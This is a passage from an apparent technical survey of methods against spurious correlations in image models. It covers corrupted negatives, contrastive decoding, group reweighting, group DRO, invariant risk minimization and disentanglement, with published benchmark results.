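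The proviso matters because the generator can otherwise learn the wrong proportions. Suppose half of the real photographs show birds facing left and half show birds facing right, and someone uses right-facing birds as negatives with λ = 0.75. The mixture then matches the real images when only a third of the generator's birds face right.

With limited data, suitable negatives can improve the generator even though they don't change the theoretical optimum. An ordinary discriminator gave almost the same output for a photograph and its shuffled version, so it did little to make the generator get the overall structure right. Training with shuffled negatives separated the two outputs by about 10 on the log-odds scale and improved the image-quality score (FID) from 18.64 to 12.61.

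### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains a representation without labels. It makes the representations of two altered versions of the same photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar. Sinha and colleagues also make the representations of corrupted photographs dissimilar to those of real ones. They prove that the ideal representation then maps real and corrupted photographs to disjoint regions.

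A representation can place the two kinds of image in disjoint regions and still keep the features they share. For example, it could encode the lake in one number and the presence of shuffling in another, and a classifier could still use the lake.

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, applied the idea to robustness. They make a negative by cutting squares from random places in a photograph and tiling them into a new image. Let s₊ be the similarity between the representations of two ordinary versions of a photograph, s₋ the similarity between the photograph and its corrupted version, and s_n the similarity to another photograph n. The loss is

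−log { exp(s₊/τ) / [exp(s₊/τ) + exp(α s₋/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_n/τ)] }

Here τ is a fixed setting, and α controls how strongly the loss penalizes similarity to the corrupted version. Because α is inside the exponential, small changes in α have large effects on the loss. If τ is 0.2 and s₋ is 0.4, the corrupted image adds about 55 to the denominator when α is 2 and about 400 when α is 3. An unrelated photograph with a similarity of zero adds 1 in either case.

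Ge and colleagues trained on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection. They then tested the representations on photographs, sketches and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons:

| Training | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without corrupted images | 77.9% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| α = 2 | 79.4% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| α = 3 | 75.6% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

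A moderate penalty improved all three results. A stronger one raised accuracy further on sketches, where texture is of little use, but lowered it on photographs. For example, at α = 3, accuracy in naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy in recognizing that the animal was a dog fell by only 0.1 points. Fur texture helps distinguish breeds, so it is partly a semantic feature for that task, but the loss suppressed it anyway. On the full ImageNet, α = 2 raised accuracy on sketches by only 1.1 points, in a single run.

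The method can also suppress a shortcut that the corruption preserves. Contrastive learning normally changes the colours of each version of a photograph, because otherwise the network can match the versions by colour alone. Without colour changes, accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 70.4%. Adding the tiled negatives raised it to 76.4%, because their colours are nearly the same as the original's and the network can't use colour to tell them apart from it.

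### Losses on a classifier's predictions

Qin and colleagues studied vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares. One still recognized 57.8% of ImageNet photographs after they shuffled squares 32 pixels wide, compared with 0.1% by chance. They then trained a network only on shuffled images. Its accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs was 79.1%, about 5 points below that of a normally trained network. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, its accuracy was 17 points lower than with normal training, a drop of nearly half.

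The features that survive shuffling are therefore useful on familiar photographs but much less so on renditions. The experiment does not show that they are nuisances, because the network also could not learn shapes, which matter more in cartoons.

To reduce reliance on these features, Qin and colleagues add λ × L_neg to the ordinary loss. If m_k(x) is the probability that the network gives label k and there are K labels, two of their choices for L_neg are

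uniform-label loss: −(1/K) Σ_k log m_k(T(x))

distance loss: −‖m(x) − m(T(x))‖₂

The uniform-label loss is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability on a corrupted image. The distance loss is lower when the network's predictions for the intact and corrupted versions differ more. It uses probabilities because maximizing the distance between raw scores made training numerically unstable. The third option adds corrupted images to a contrastive loss that uses labels.

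The gains were consistent but modest. The table includes ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. The last two rows show a network with ten times as much pretraining data and standard positive augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Rotated squares, uniform-label loss | 78.2% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
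| Rotated squares, distance loss | 77.8% | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| More pretraining | 84.4% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| More pretraining, shuffled squares, distance loss | 84.5% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

The improvement of about one point on ImageNet-R is small compared with the 17-point gap between the network trained on shuffled images and the ordinary one.

### Why the guarantee for reweighting does not carry over

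The ordinary loss depends only on the network's predictions for intact images, and the added uniform-label loss only on its predictions for corrupted ones. If no corrupted image could also be an intact one, a very flexible network trained on unlimited data can minimize each loss separately. Its best predictions for intact images are then the same as in ordinary training, so the odds of "waterbird" for the duck pasted onto a forest stay at one to three.

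The theorem about generators uses the same reasoning. Leaving the optimum unchanged is right for a generator, which is meant to reproduce the training distribution, but it is a problem for a classifier whose training data contain a spurious correlation, because the optimal classifier for those data uses that correlation.

The distance loss can make the error worse. The network can assign the shuffled duck to "waterbird" with certainty, then increase the distance by becoming more confident that the intact duck is a landbird. With λ = 0.5, the probability of "landbird" that minimizes the loss for the intact image rises from 75% to 84%.

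Reweighting, by contrast, changes the optimum for intact images. With exact weights, the optimal model gives the duck three-to-one odds in favour of "waterbird". Puli, Joshi and colleagues also bound the error when the weights are inexact. The work on direct losses contains no comparable result for a changing nuisance.

Direct losses can still help because real networks tend to process a lake similarly whether or not the bird in front of it is intact, so reducing the lake's influence on corrupted images also reduces it on intact ones. The two losses compete if some intact and corrupted images look alike, for example because reeds hide the bird. Suppose 90% of such intact images with a lake are labeled "waterbird". If the look-alike intact and corrupted images are equally common and λ is 1, the combined loss is lowest when the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 70%, halfway between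 90% and the uniform target of 50%. The uniform target is appropriate only for balanced classes. In the original Waterbirds data, an uninformative background should leave the probability of "landbird" at its base rate of 77%.

Another difference is that the added losses of Qin and colleagues, except the contrastive one, do not use the labels of the corrupted images. Ge and colleagues use no labels at all during this training, so their contrastive loss discourages lake features equally whether 95% or 50% of waterbirds appear on lakes. Weights would differ between these two cases, and would all be close to 1 if the corrupted image did not help to predict the label.

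Either approach can make a model rely less on semantic features that survive the corruption, since exact weights also break the link between those features and the label. But direct losses penalize a surviving feature even when there is no evidence in the training data that its link to the label is a problem.

The main experiments do not show how much this matters for spurious correlations. Sketches, renditions and degraded photographs change how the images look, whereas a nuisance-varying family changes only how often each nuisance occurs with each label. Better accuracy on sketches is therefore not direct evidence of robustness to a reversed correlation between background and label.

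### Recognizing the corruption

A network can satisfy these losses by detecting that an image is corrupted. Shuffled or tiled squares meet at straight seams, and Ge and colleagues note that a single convolutional layer could detect them. The network could then assign every label equal probability when it finds seams, while still using the lake in images without them.

Qin and colleagues found that training with any of their losses reduced accuracy on corrupted images to nearly chance. That result alone doesn't show whether the network ignores the features that survive the corruption or detects the seams it creates.

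Images without seams are a better test of whether the networks did more than detect seams, and two results suggest that they did. Ge and colleagues also generated smooth textures from each photograph but did not use them when training with tiled squares. This training still reduced the average similarity between a photograph and its texture image from 0.41 to 0.19 at α = 3. Qin and colleagues used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Their training reduced the share of these images that the network classified by texture from 71.7% to 66.5%, which is a small change.

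Ge and colleagues vary the size of the squares to make the seams less predictable. The earlier test of copying seams onto an intact image is also useful here. If the network's confidence drops sharply, it has probably learned to detect the corruption.

### Reinforcement learning with masked images

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar loss to models that answer questions about images, where the unwanted shortcut is to guess the answer from the question alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. They add a reward for a large KL divergence between the model's output probabilities given the original image and those given a copy with, for example, 60% of its squares masked.

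For a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. More than half of this gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Masking random squares worked better than masking the most prominent objects.

The KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it by making its original answer ever less likely under the masked image. Wang and colleagues found that this could make performance collapse, with increasingly random outputs for both images. They prevent it by penalizing randomness in both outputs. Qin and colleagues' distance loss is less prone to this problem because the distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed √2.

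Two later methods constrain the comparison in other ways. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) uses altered videos and blocks the gradient through the output for the altered version. The loss directly changes only the output for the original, so training does not directly reward strange answers to altered videos. *CPPO* (2026) adds a second altered image that preserves the relevant information. The model's output should stay similar for that image and change for the one that removes the information, so the model is less able to succeed by reacting to every alteration.

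### Subtracting the output on a distorted image

Visual contrastive decoding needs no training at all. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, developed it for models that describe objects missing from an image. Such a model may mention a fork because the image shows a dining table. They run the model on the original image and on a copy with added noise, then compute a new score for each possible next word:

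new score = (1 + α) × score with the original − α × score with the noisy copy

The noisy copy should make the model rely more on which things usually occur together. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, for instance, the model gave "black" a lower probability and favoured more conventional banana colours. Subtracting the noisy scores should therefore reduce the effect of these associations.

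The formula does not remove the nuisance's influence even under ideal conditions. Suppose a classifier's odds are the product of the evidence from the bird and the evidence from the background, and the distortion removes only the bird. The new odds are then

(bird × background)^(1 + α) / background^α = bird^(1 + α) × background

The bird evidence becomes stronger, but the background evidence keeps its full weight. For the duck on a forest, α = 1 gives 3² × 1/9, or even odds. Subtracting the corrupted score once from the ordinary score, without the extra factor, would give the correct odds of three to one.

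The subtraction can also penalize words that follow from grammar and common sense, because the model may still predict them from a noisy image. Leng and colleagues therefore exclude any word whose original probability is less than β times that of the most likely word, usually with β = 0.1. They tested the method on POPE, which asks whether an object is in an image and has "yes" as the answer to half its questions. On one image collection, with absent objects chosen at random, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. However, the baseline sampled each answer from the model's probabilities rather than taking the most likely one.

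*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared the method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely answer. Greedy decoding alone reached 87.1% on the same kind of questions. The exclusion rule explains much of the earlier gain, because it often turns random choice into greedy decoding. For example, if "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" has 8.8%, "yes" falls just below the 9.1% threshold and only "no" remains.

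Contrastive decoding did not consistently improve on greedy decoding. The adversarial questions in the table are about absent objects that often appear with the objects in the image, so they test for spurious correlations more directly than the other questions.

| Method | Random objects: accuracy | Random objects: "yes" | Adversarial objects: accuracy | Adversarial objects: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
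| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

Yin and colleagues found that the noisy images mostly made the model answer "no". Subtracting those scores pushed it towards "yes", regardless of the image. This helped on the random questions, where it had answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the adversarial ones, where it already answered "yes" too often. Adding an instruction to prefer "yes" produced similar gains.

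*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside LLaVA-1.5. The size of the push against "yes" distinguished wrong "yes" answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.523, barely above chance. Contrastive decoding moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". Adding one constant to every "yes" score gave 86.9% accuracy, better than greedy decoding and all three contrastive methods tested.

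The explanation resembles leakage from a poor semantic corruption. The model's processing of the noisy image still contained much of the information about whether the object was present, so the subtraction cancelled information it should have preserved. Wang and colleagues chose masking because they had observed that even strong noise often leaves objects recognizable.

Bendre and colleagues also tested newer models on captioning. The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object, so lower is better.

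| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Random choice with the exclusion rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

On LLaVA-1.5, replacing the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4%, which was also better than the real adjustment. These results are strong evidence against visual contrastive decoding with noise, but they don't cover every distortion. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps only the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the question, which is closer to masking the semantic features. Such methods still need to be compared with greedy decoding, and they require extra computation for the distorted image.

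### Selecting test images for further training

Corrupted inputs can also help decide which predictions to trust. Test-time adaptation continues to train a model on unlabelled test images, usually by making it more certain of its most confident predictions. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate, and that existing adaptation methods lowered worst-group accuracy below the original model's.

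Its method, Destroy Your Object (DeYO), shuffles squares of each test image and measures how much the probability of the predicted label falls. If the model gives a duck pictured against a forest a 95% probability of being a landbird, and still gives 93% after shuffling, the prediction probably depends little on shape. DeYO excludes such images and trains the model on images with confident predictions that shuffling weakens substantially. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy above the original model's. On coloured digits, it was the only adaptation method tested to exceed 50% accuracy in the worst group.

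A large fall in probability after shuffling does not prove that the prediction used the right features. The model may be reacting to the seams between shuffled pieces, or shuffling may have destroyed a nuisance feature that depends on the arrangement of the image. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reuses the shuffling test but also changes colours and textures while preserving the object, to check whether the prediction remains stable when only the image's style changes.

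## Comparison with group reweighting and invariance penalties

Negative augmentation requires knowledge of the semantic features, while most other methods for spurious correlations require a record of the nuisance or of the setting each example came from. The methods also differ in the nuisances they can handle, the guarantees they offer, the resources they require and how robust their models have been in tests.

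### Methods that use group labels

Balanced subsampling keeps the same number of training examples from each combination of label and nuisance. The smallest of the four groups in the original Waterbirds training data has 56 images, so subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795. The background then no longer predicts the kind of bird, but discarding images also loses information about what birds look like. Oversampling keeps all the data and repeats images from the small groups. On average this is equivalent to weighting, so a large network can still memorize the repeated images.

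Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains for the worst group directly:

minimize over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among all groups g

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by e^(η × loss) whenever it processes examples from that group. It then trains on the weighted loss. With η = 0.01, a group with a loss of 1.1 has ten times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1 after about 230 updates of each.

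The guarantee follows from the definition of the nuisance-varying family. Images within a group have the same distribution in every setting, so the average loss in any setting D is

Σ_g p_D(g) L_g ≤ largest L_g

A model with a low loss in its worst group therefore has a low loss on every distribution in the family. The bound holds even if waterbirds become more common, whereas NuRD can correct for such a change only if developers know the new label frequencies. But the bound applies to the loss on new data. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so further training on the objective barely changes the network.

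Group DRO also raises the weight of groups that are hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious correlation. If photographs of waterbirds on land are blurred, their loss stays high even if the network ignores the background, and the other groups have less influence on training.

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, takes much less computation. Developers train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. They need nuisance labels only for this set. The method assumes that the network has already learned to recognize the birds and merely gives the background too much weight, because refitting the last layer cannot add a feature that the frozen layers lack.

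### When every group contains one image

Group methods fail when the nuisance has too many possible values. For Waterbirds, Puli, Zhang and colleagues used the image border as the nuisance, and each border is a list of 35,280 numbers. Each photograph has its own border, so each group typically contains only one image.

When each group contains only one image, balanced subsampling keeps the whole training set, including its spurious correlation. Group DRO minimizes the largest loss on any single image, which encourages memorization and means that one mislabelled image can determine the objective. Last-layer retraining has no balanced set to use because no border appears with both labels.

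A biased model avoids the problem by learning from similar borders. If blue borders usually surround waterbirds, the model can estimate p(y | z) for a new blue border, and that estimate gives a usable weight.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to recover groups from a biased model, though they did not test it. The label and the nuisance are independent given p(y | z), so images whose borders give the same probability of "waterbird" can be assigned the same nuisance value. In the 90% version of Waterbirds, a good biased model would give probabilities near 0.9 or 0.1, and grouping the images by these values would roughly separate water backgrounds from land backgrounds. A biased model trained on corrupted images could supply groups in the same way.

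Another option is permutation weighting, which Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, used to correct image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model scores concepts that people can recognize, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and predicts the label from the scores. A person marks the concepts that should not matter, and their scores form a nuisance v with several continuous values. The weights come from three steps:

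1. Copy the data and shuffle the labels, which breaks any link between y and v.
2. Train a classifier to estimate η, the probability that a pair (y, v) comes from the shuffled copy.
3. Give each original example the weight η/(1 − η).

For an ideal classifier, this weight equals p(y)p(v)/p(y, v), which simplifies to p(y)/p(y | v). NuRD uses the same weight, so the two methods differ only in how they estimate it.

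In sessions with six users, weighting alone changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.9 ± 2.7% to 74.2 ± 4.8% for one type of concept model, and from 25.8 ± 3.0% to 55.6 ± 15.2% for another. Adding altered images raised the first model's accuracy to 79.4 ± 4.3% and lowered the second's to 51.9 ± 16.2%. Deleting the marked concepts reduced the second model's accuracy to 13.9%. The spreads are too wide to estimate the benefit precisely.

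If the nuisance z is also available at prediction time, the classifier can take it as an extra input, as in shift-stable prediction, which learns p_⊥(y | x, z). The pair (x, z) is always uncorrelating because it already includes z, so learning z again adds no information about the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues note that no other uncorrelating representation predicts better. A hospital that always records its scanner could use this approach even with detailed scanner information.

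Group methods are preferable when the nuisance is known and takes few values, and the data include enough examples of every combination of nuisance and label. They then use the nuisance itself and avoid the risk that a corruption leaves semantic features in the input. But each additional binary nuisance doubles the number of groups. The skin-lesion data that Enouen and Galhotra used have 128 groups, and they reported AUC on those data instead of worst-group accuracy.

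### What invariance conditions demand

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation r on which one classifier w is the best possible in every setting e:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w, r), where w must minimize R_e(w, r) in every setting e

Here R_e is the average loss in setting e. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so a common version multiplies the network's scores by a number s and adds λ times the squared slope of R_e with respect to s at s = 1. If the slope is not zero, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in that setting, so the classifier is not optimal there.

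Other methods require the representation to be independent of a recorded nuisance. As Puli, Zhang and colleagues describe them, Makar and colleagues penalize dependence between representation and nuisance, while Veitch and colleagues penalize the dependence that remains once the label is known. Under the nuisance-varying family, the three conditions have these meanings:

| Condition | What must stay the same |
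|---|---|
| IRM | p_e(y \| r), across the settings in the training data |
| Independence from the nuisance, under p_⊥ | Σ_y p(y) p(r \| y, z), across all nuisance values |
| Independence from the nuisance given the label | p(r \| y, z), across all nuisance values |

With enough variety among the settings, IRM demands the same as independence given the label. Suppose nearly all waterbirds appear on background a and nearly all landbirds on background b. Then the odds of "waterbird" given r are close to

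[p(waterbird)/p(landbird)] × [p(r | waterbird, a)/p(r | landbird, b)]

These odds can stay the same for every choice of a and b only if neither probability depends on the background. The argument requires that each value of r can occur with both labels. If the bird always determines the label, a representation may include the background without violating IRM, because the background never changes the prediction. IRM is a weaker constraint when there are only a few settings of a and b.

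Independence from the nuisance alone is also weaker. A classifier could always be right on lakes but right only 40% of the time in forests, for both kinds of bird. If both kinds are equally common, it answers "waterbird" half the time on either background, so its answers are independent of the background under p_⊥. Yet it does worse than chance when almost all the backgrounds are forests. Makar and colleagues also assume that part of the input depends on the label but not on the nuisance, and that once this part and the nuisance are known, the rest of the input gives no more information about the label.

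Requiring independence from the nuisance given the label rules out this classifier, because its predictions for waterbirds depend on the background. NuRD's joint penalty enforces this conditional independence, because the label and nuisance are already independent under p_⊥.

Veitch and colleagues derive their condition from a stronger idea, counterfactual invariance, which requires a particular photograph's representation to stay the same if its background changes. Puli, Zhang and colleagues point out that the theory in both works covers only discrete nuisances, and that the algorithms need those nuisances to take few values.

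### Why nuisance values cannot stand in for settings

A developer with data from one hospital or photo collection can split it by the nuisance to create settings for IRM, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues explain why this fails when the inputs in those settings do not overlap.

Take the coloured digits from their experiments, where the digit matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 90% of the time. Splitting by colour gives one setting with only red images and one with only green images. If digit and colour are independent given the label, the best predictor for the combined data gives label 1 these probabilities:

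| Image | Probability of label 1 | Setting where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Red, digit suggests 0 | 4% | Red |
| Red, digit suggests 1 | 25% | Red |
| Green, digit suggests 0 | 75% | Green |
| Green, digit suggests 1 | 96% | Green |

This predictor relies heavily on colour, but the probability it assigns to each image is correct in the only setting where that image occurs. It therefore satisfies the IRM condition and has the lowest possible loss, so IRM returns the same classifier as ordinary training.

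In real settings, the data overlap. In a second dataset where colour matched the label only 70% of the time, a red image whose digit suggests 1 would have label 1 in 56% of cases, compared with 25% in the first. No single predicted probability for such an image is correct in both datasets, so IRM's penalty discourages using colour.

Methods that match the distribution of representations within each label have nothing to match when the nuisance is an image border, because each "setting" then has only one image and therefore one label.

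Puli, Zhang and colleagues suggest using nuisance randomization to create new settings, but leave this for future work. The weighted data contain the same kinds of images as the original data but have a different relation between nuisance and label, so they could serve as a second setting for IRM.

### When invariance discards useful information

A feature that depends only on the nuisance can still help to predict the label. Suppose one measurement equals y + z and another equals z, where y is the label and z is the nuisance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves y. A method that discarded every measurement that depends on the nuisance would lose both. An invariance condition on the final representation allows the difference, because it does not depend on z.

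In other cases even that condition reduces accuracy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here in terms of fog. Half of the photographs are foggy, and each photograph shows whether there is fog. A feature b matches the label 90% of the time in clear weather but is random in fog. The label and fog are independent, and the labels are equally common. A classifier that uses both b and the fog assigns 90% probability to the label b indicates in clear weather and 50% to each label in fog, and it is right 70% of the time. Its representation is uncorrelating, so the earlier guarantee applies.

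Once a photograph is known to be foggy, its contents give no further information about the label. Any representation therefore has the same distribution for both labels in fog. An invariant representation must also be independent of fog given the label, so each label must have the same distribution in clear weather as in fog. The representation then contains no information about the label in either condition, and accuracy falls to 50%. Fog is useful here because it indicates how far to trust the other evidence.

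There are good reasons to accept this drawback, and NuRD does so to close the loophole described earlier. Puli, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a representation independent of the nuisance given the label improves on ignoring the input by the same amount in every setting. This amount is the mutual information between the representation and the label under p_⊥. The most informative of these representations is therefore the best of them in every setting, and developers can predict its performance in settings they have not seen. This helps when a medical model will move between hospitals. If the nuisance is a patient's sex, equal accuracy for both sexes within each diagnosis may also be a goal in itself.

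IRM has the further advantage that nobody has to name the nuisance, as in the coloured-digit tasks of Lin and colleagues.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Knowledge for training | Nuisances it can handle | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced subsampling | Nuisance of each example | Few values | Label and nuisance are independent in the sample | Loses most of the data when the pairing is strong |
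| Group DRO | Nuisance of each example | Few values | Loss in any mixture of groups is at most that of the worst group | Labels, and care to avoid overfitting |
| Last-layer retraining | Nuisance of a small set | Few values | None if the frozen network lacks the semantic features | Small labelled set; very fast fitting |
| IRM | Setting of each example | Unnamed nuisances that vary between settings | One classifier is optimal in every training setting | Data from several settings |
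| Independence given the label | Nuisance of each example | Few values, or many with a critic | Same accuracy across the family | Measuring dependence; possible loss of useful evidence |
| Weighting with a semantic corruption | Form or position of the semantic features | Any that survive the corruption | Same weights as the recorded nuisance, if the corruption meets both requirements | A second model and a leakage test |

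### A benchmark of disentanglement in medical images

Disentanglement methods divide a representation into a part for the label and a part for the nuisance, and penalize dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several of these methods under the same conditions on three tasks. The tasks are classifying handwritten digits as low or high, with line thickness as the nuisance; detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance; and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial image filter as the nuisance.

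In training, 95% of examples followed the usual pairing of label and nuisance. Müller and Berens trained five models per method on different parts of the data and selected each by its validation loss. The table gives the AUC (in percent) and its standard deviation on test sets with the pairing reversed. The last two columns cover only the X-ray task. They give a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the patient's sex from the part meant for the label (chance is 50%) and the training time.

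| Method | Digits | Lung fluid | Drusen | Sex from label part | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 ± 3 | 46 ± 4 | 74 ± 15 | 85% | 6 |
| Oversampling | 97 ± 0 | 84 ± 5 | 90 ± 9 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial classifier | 96 ± 1 | 64 ± 4 | 93 ± 5 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 92 ± 1 | 49 ± 9 | 88 ± 5 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 98 ± 0 | 85 ± 4 | 98 ± 0 | 54% | 3 |
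| MINE | 98 ± 1 | 85 ± 3 | 97 ± 1 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 82 ± 3 | 82% | 5 |

The adversarial classifier trains one undivided representation so that a second classifier cannot predict the nuisance from it. MINE (the critic-based penalty mentioned earlier) and distance correlation measure statistical dependence.

Oversampling alone achieved most of the improvement on two tasks. On X-rays it nearly matched the best methods, although the model's representation still contained a fair amount of information about the patient's sex. A classifier does not have to use such information, as in Yu and colleagues' comparison of penalties on Waterbirds.

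Distance correlation worked much better with oversampling, probably because penalizing dependence under the original training distribution conflicts with accurate prediction. When label and nuisance agree in 95% of the training data, two parts that predict them well must be strongly dependent. Oversampling removes most of this conflict by approximating p_⊥. MINE did well without oversampling, so the conflict does not make every penalty ineffective.

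A simpler explanation for the poor results of maximum mean discrepancy may be that the formula Müller and Berens used does not measure independence. It compares the distributions of the two parts, so it is about zero even if one part is a copy of the other.

The benefit depended on the strength of the pairing. On the digits, no method beat ordinary training by much when the pairing was 85% or weaker, but the best methods gained 25 to 30 points when it was 98%.

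### Clustering without group labels

Li and colleagues tested a method based on their result that a strong nuisance pulls minority examples towards the average of the wrong class. The method first splits each class by which class average each example is closer to. It then averages the two parts with equal weight to estimate the class average without the spurious correlation, and rescales the features of a frozen network to bring examples closer to that estimate. Finally, it retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from the presumed majority and minority.

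The table shows worst-group accuracy. MNLI here tests for reliance on negation words.

| Method | Nuisance labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Clustering | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

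Clustering and group DRO both average 82.0% over the four datasets. Clustering scored lower on three of them and matches group DRO's average only because it scored higher on CivilComments. Li and colleagues give a spread only for their own method, and their figures for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA match those that Liu and colleagues published. The table therefore probably combines results from separate experiments, which makes small differences unreliable.

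In their ablation on Waterbirds, rescaling the features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, balanced retraining alone to 86.9%, and both together to 91.4%. When random examples replaced the two parts, rescaling reached only 74.0%, so the gain depends on finding the right groups.

The corrections took seconds once the ordinary network was trained. But the method learned its rescaling from validation data, which in Waterbirds are balanced between backgrounds. Li and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit weak nuisances. On a chest X-ray task, it reached 70.2% in the worst group, compared with 31.2% for ordinary training and 74.5% for group DRO.

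### Weighted contrastive learning

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling to ten images per group. A frozen pretrained network turns these images into representations, which the method averages for each nuisance value. Every other training image gets the nuisance label whose average is most similar to its own representation. The method then trains a small additional network with a contrastive loss that pulls together images of the same class, giving the most weight to pairs from the same patient that differ in the nuisance. In Waterbirds, bird species takes the place of the patient.

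The fairest comparison is with a simple classifier on the same frozen features, with and without weights based on the same estimated nuisance labels:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Collapsed lung in X-rays | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| With group weights | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1 ± 0.8% | 73.0 ± 0.6% | 65.0 ± 3.8% |

Group weights account for most of the improvement on all three datasets, and for nearly all of it on the X-rays. The spread is measured across five training runs on the same test images. The smallest group in the skin-cancer test set has only 27 images, so an accuracy of 65% in that group would have an additional standard error of about nine points. When 20% of the initial annotations were wrong, the skin-cancer result fell to 58.9%, about the same as with group weights alone.

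Nadir and colleagues also report lower scores for Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, but those methods used a different pretrained network, so the gap may not come from the training method.

### Decoy prompts

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, use an idea similar to the biased model. They adapt CLIP by learning a prompt, a short list of vectors that replaces words such as "a photo of a". They also train decoy prompts to classify the training images while keeping them far in meaning from ordinary handwritten prompts, so that the decoys rely on shortcuts. A penalty then keeps the main prompt's average text representation perpendicular to that of the decoys.

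The decoy experiments measured accuracy on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause mistakes. Over 11 datasets, accuracy on attacked images from classes absent in training was 11.0% with an earlier prompt-learning method, 15.7% with the decoys, and 13.2% with the decoys but without the perpendicularity penalty. A robust version of CLIP reached 16.1% without prompt learning, so the decoys mostly prevented damage that prompt learning would otherwise have caused. These experiments do not reverse a relation between label and nuisance, and their scores are not comparable with worst-group accuracy.

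### Comparisons that include semantic corruptions

None of these recent studies includes a semantic corruption in its tables, and no published experiment appears to compare one with group DRO, IRM and disentanglement on the same data. Combining results across papers would not replace such a comparison, because even the studies that use chest X-rays differ in the disease, the nuisance, the strength of the pairing and the measure of accuracy.

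Puli, Joshi and colleagues provide the closest evidence by comparing corruptions with recorded nuisances within NuRD. When the recorded nuisance is one of two backgrounds or two hospitals, NuRD's weights are ordinary group weights. The best corruptions performed nearly as well as these weights, which suggests that a good corruption can replace most of the information in group labels. These results do not show how either version of NuRD would compare with group DRO or a disentanglement penalty.

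## Comparison with augmentation that changes the nuisance or the meaning

Weighting can only increase the influence of waterbirds on land that are already in the training data. Positive and counterfactual augmentation instead create new examples that break the usual pairing of bird and background, so developers can train a classifier on them without needing a biased model. The hard part is making the new examples realistic.

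### Edits by people

Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked online workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

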